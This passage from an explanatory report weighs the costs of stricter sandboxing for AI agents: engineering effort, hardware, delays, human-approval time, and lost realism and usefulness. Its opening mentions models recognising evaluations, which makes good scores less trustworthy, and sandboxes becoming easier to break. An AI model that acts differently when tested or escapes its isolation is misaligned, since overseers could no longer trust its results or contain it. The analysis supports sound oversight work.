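The new model may also be better at recognising tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists another limitation, that evaluation awareness may be more widespread than the company believes. If so, good scores become less trustworthy at the same time as the sandbox becomes easier to break.

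### What stricter isolation costs

Anthropic's security drive, which began in April, gives a rough idea of how much work stronger isolation could take. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new features. If those engineers spent two months on it, their work alone came to 25 person-years. Most of that work went into protecting the company as a whole, including its model weights and customer data, so the figure overstates the work needed for better sandboxes. Stronger isolation also requires more hardware, because a machine can hold fewer microVMs than containers and an evaluator needs extra machines to finish as quickly.

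Delays may matter more to a developer than the financial cost. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, as well as its cyber evaluations. Some were still closed at the end of August. Improving conduct also causes delays. For example, the April freeze on training environments lasted about a month.

Human approval is the slowest control. If a person took 30 seconds to check each of 100 actions in each of 200 attempts, the checking would take about 167 hours. Docker argues that approving everything removes much of the value of using agents, and that people eventually tire of it, after which their approvals protect very little. Docker would require explicit authorisation for external and destructive actions. If those were 5% of the total, checking them would take just over eight hours.

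Strict isolation also makes evaluation less realistic, because an agent without network access can't show how it treats real websites or other people's accounts. Simulated services can partly make up for this, as in Anthropic's training experiment, if the agent treats them as real. A developer could also expand real access gradually, with a monitor able to stop the run, but each step exposes outsiders to some risk without their consent.

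Restrictive sandboxes make finished products less useful to their users. Werner (2026), writing in *Why sandboxes suck* for Freestyle, which sells computing environments for agents, complains that many sandboxes give an agent a "weird half-computer". Some offer a fake filesystem and a handful of commands, while others are containers without the privileges that real work needs. He still thinks isolation itself is good.

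Stronger isolation can fix part of his complaint, because a virtual machine can give the agent a complete computer behind a firmer boundary, though it uses more memory. It can't make up for the loss of the network, because an agent that isn't allowed to contact the airline can't book the flight.
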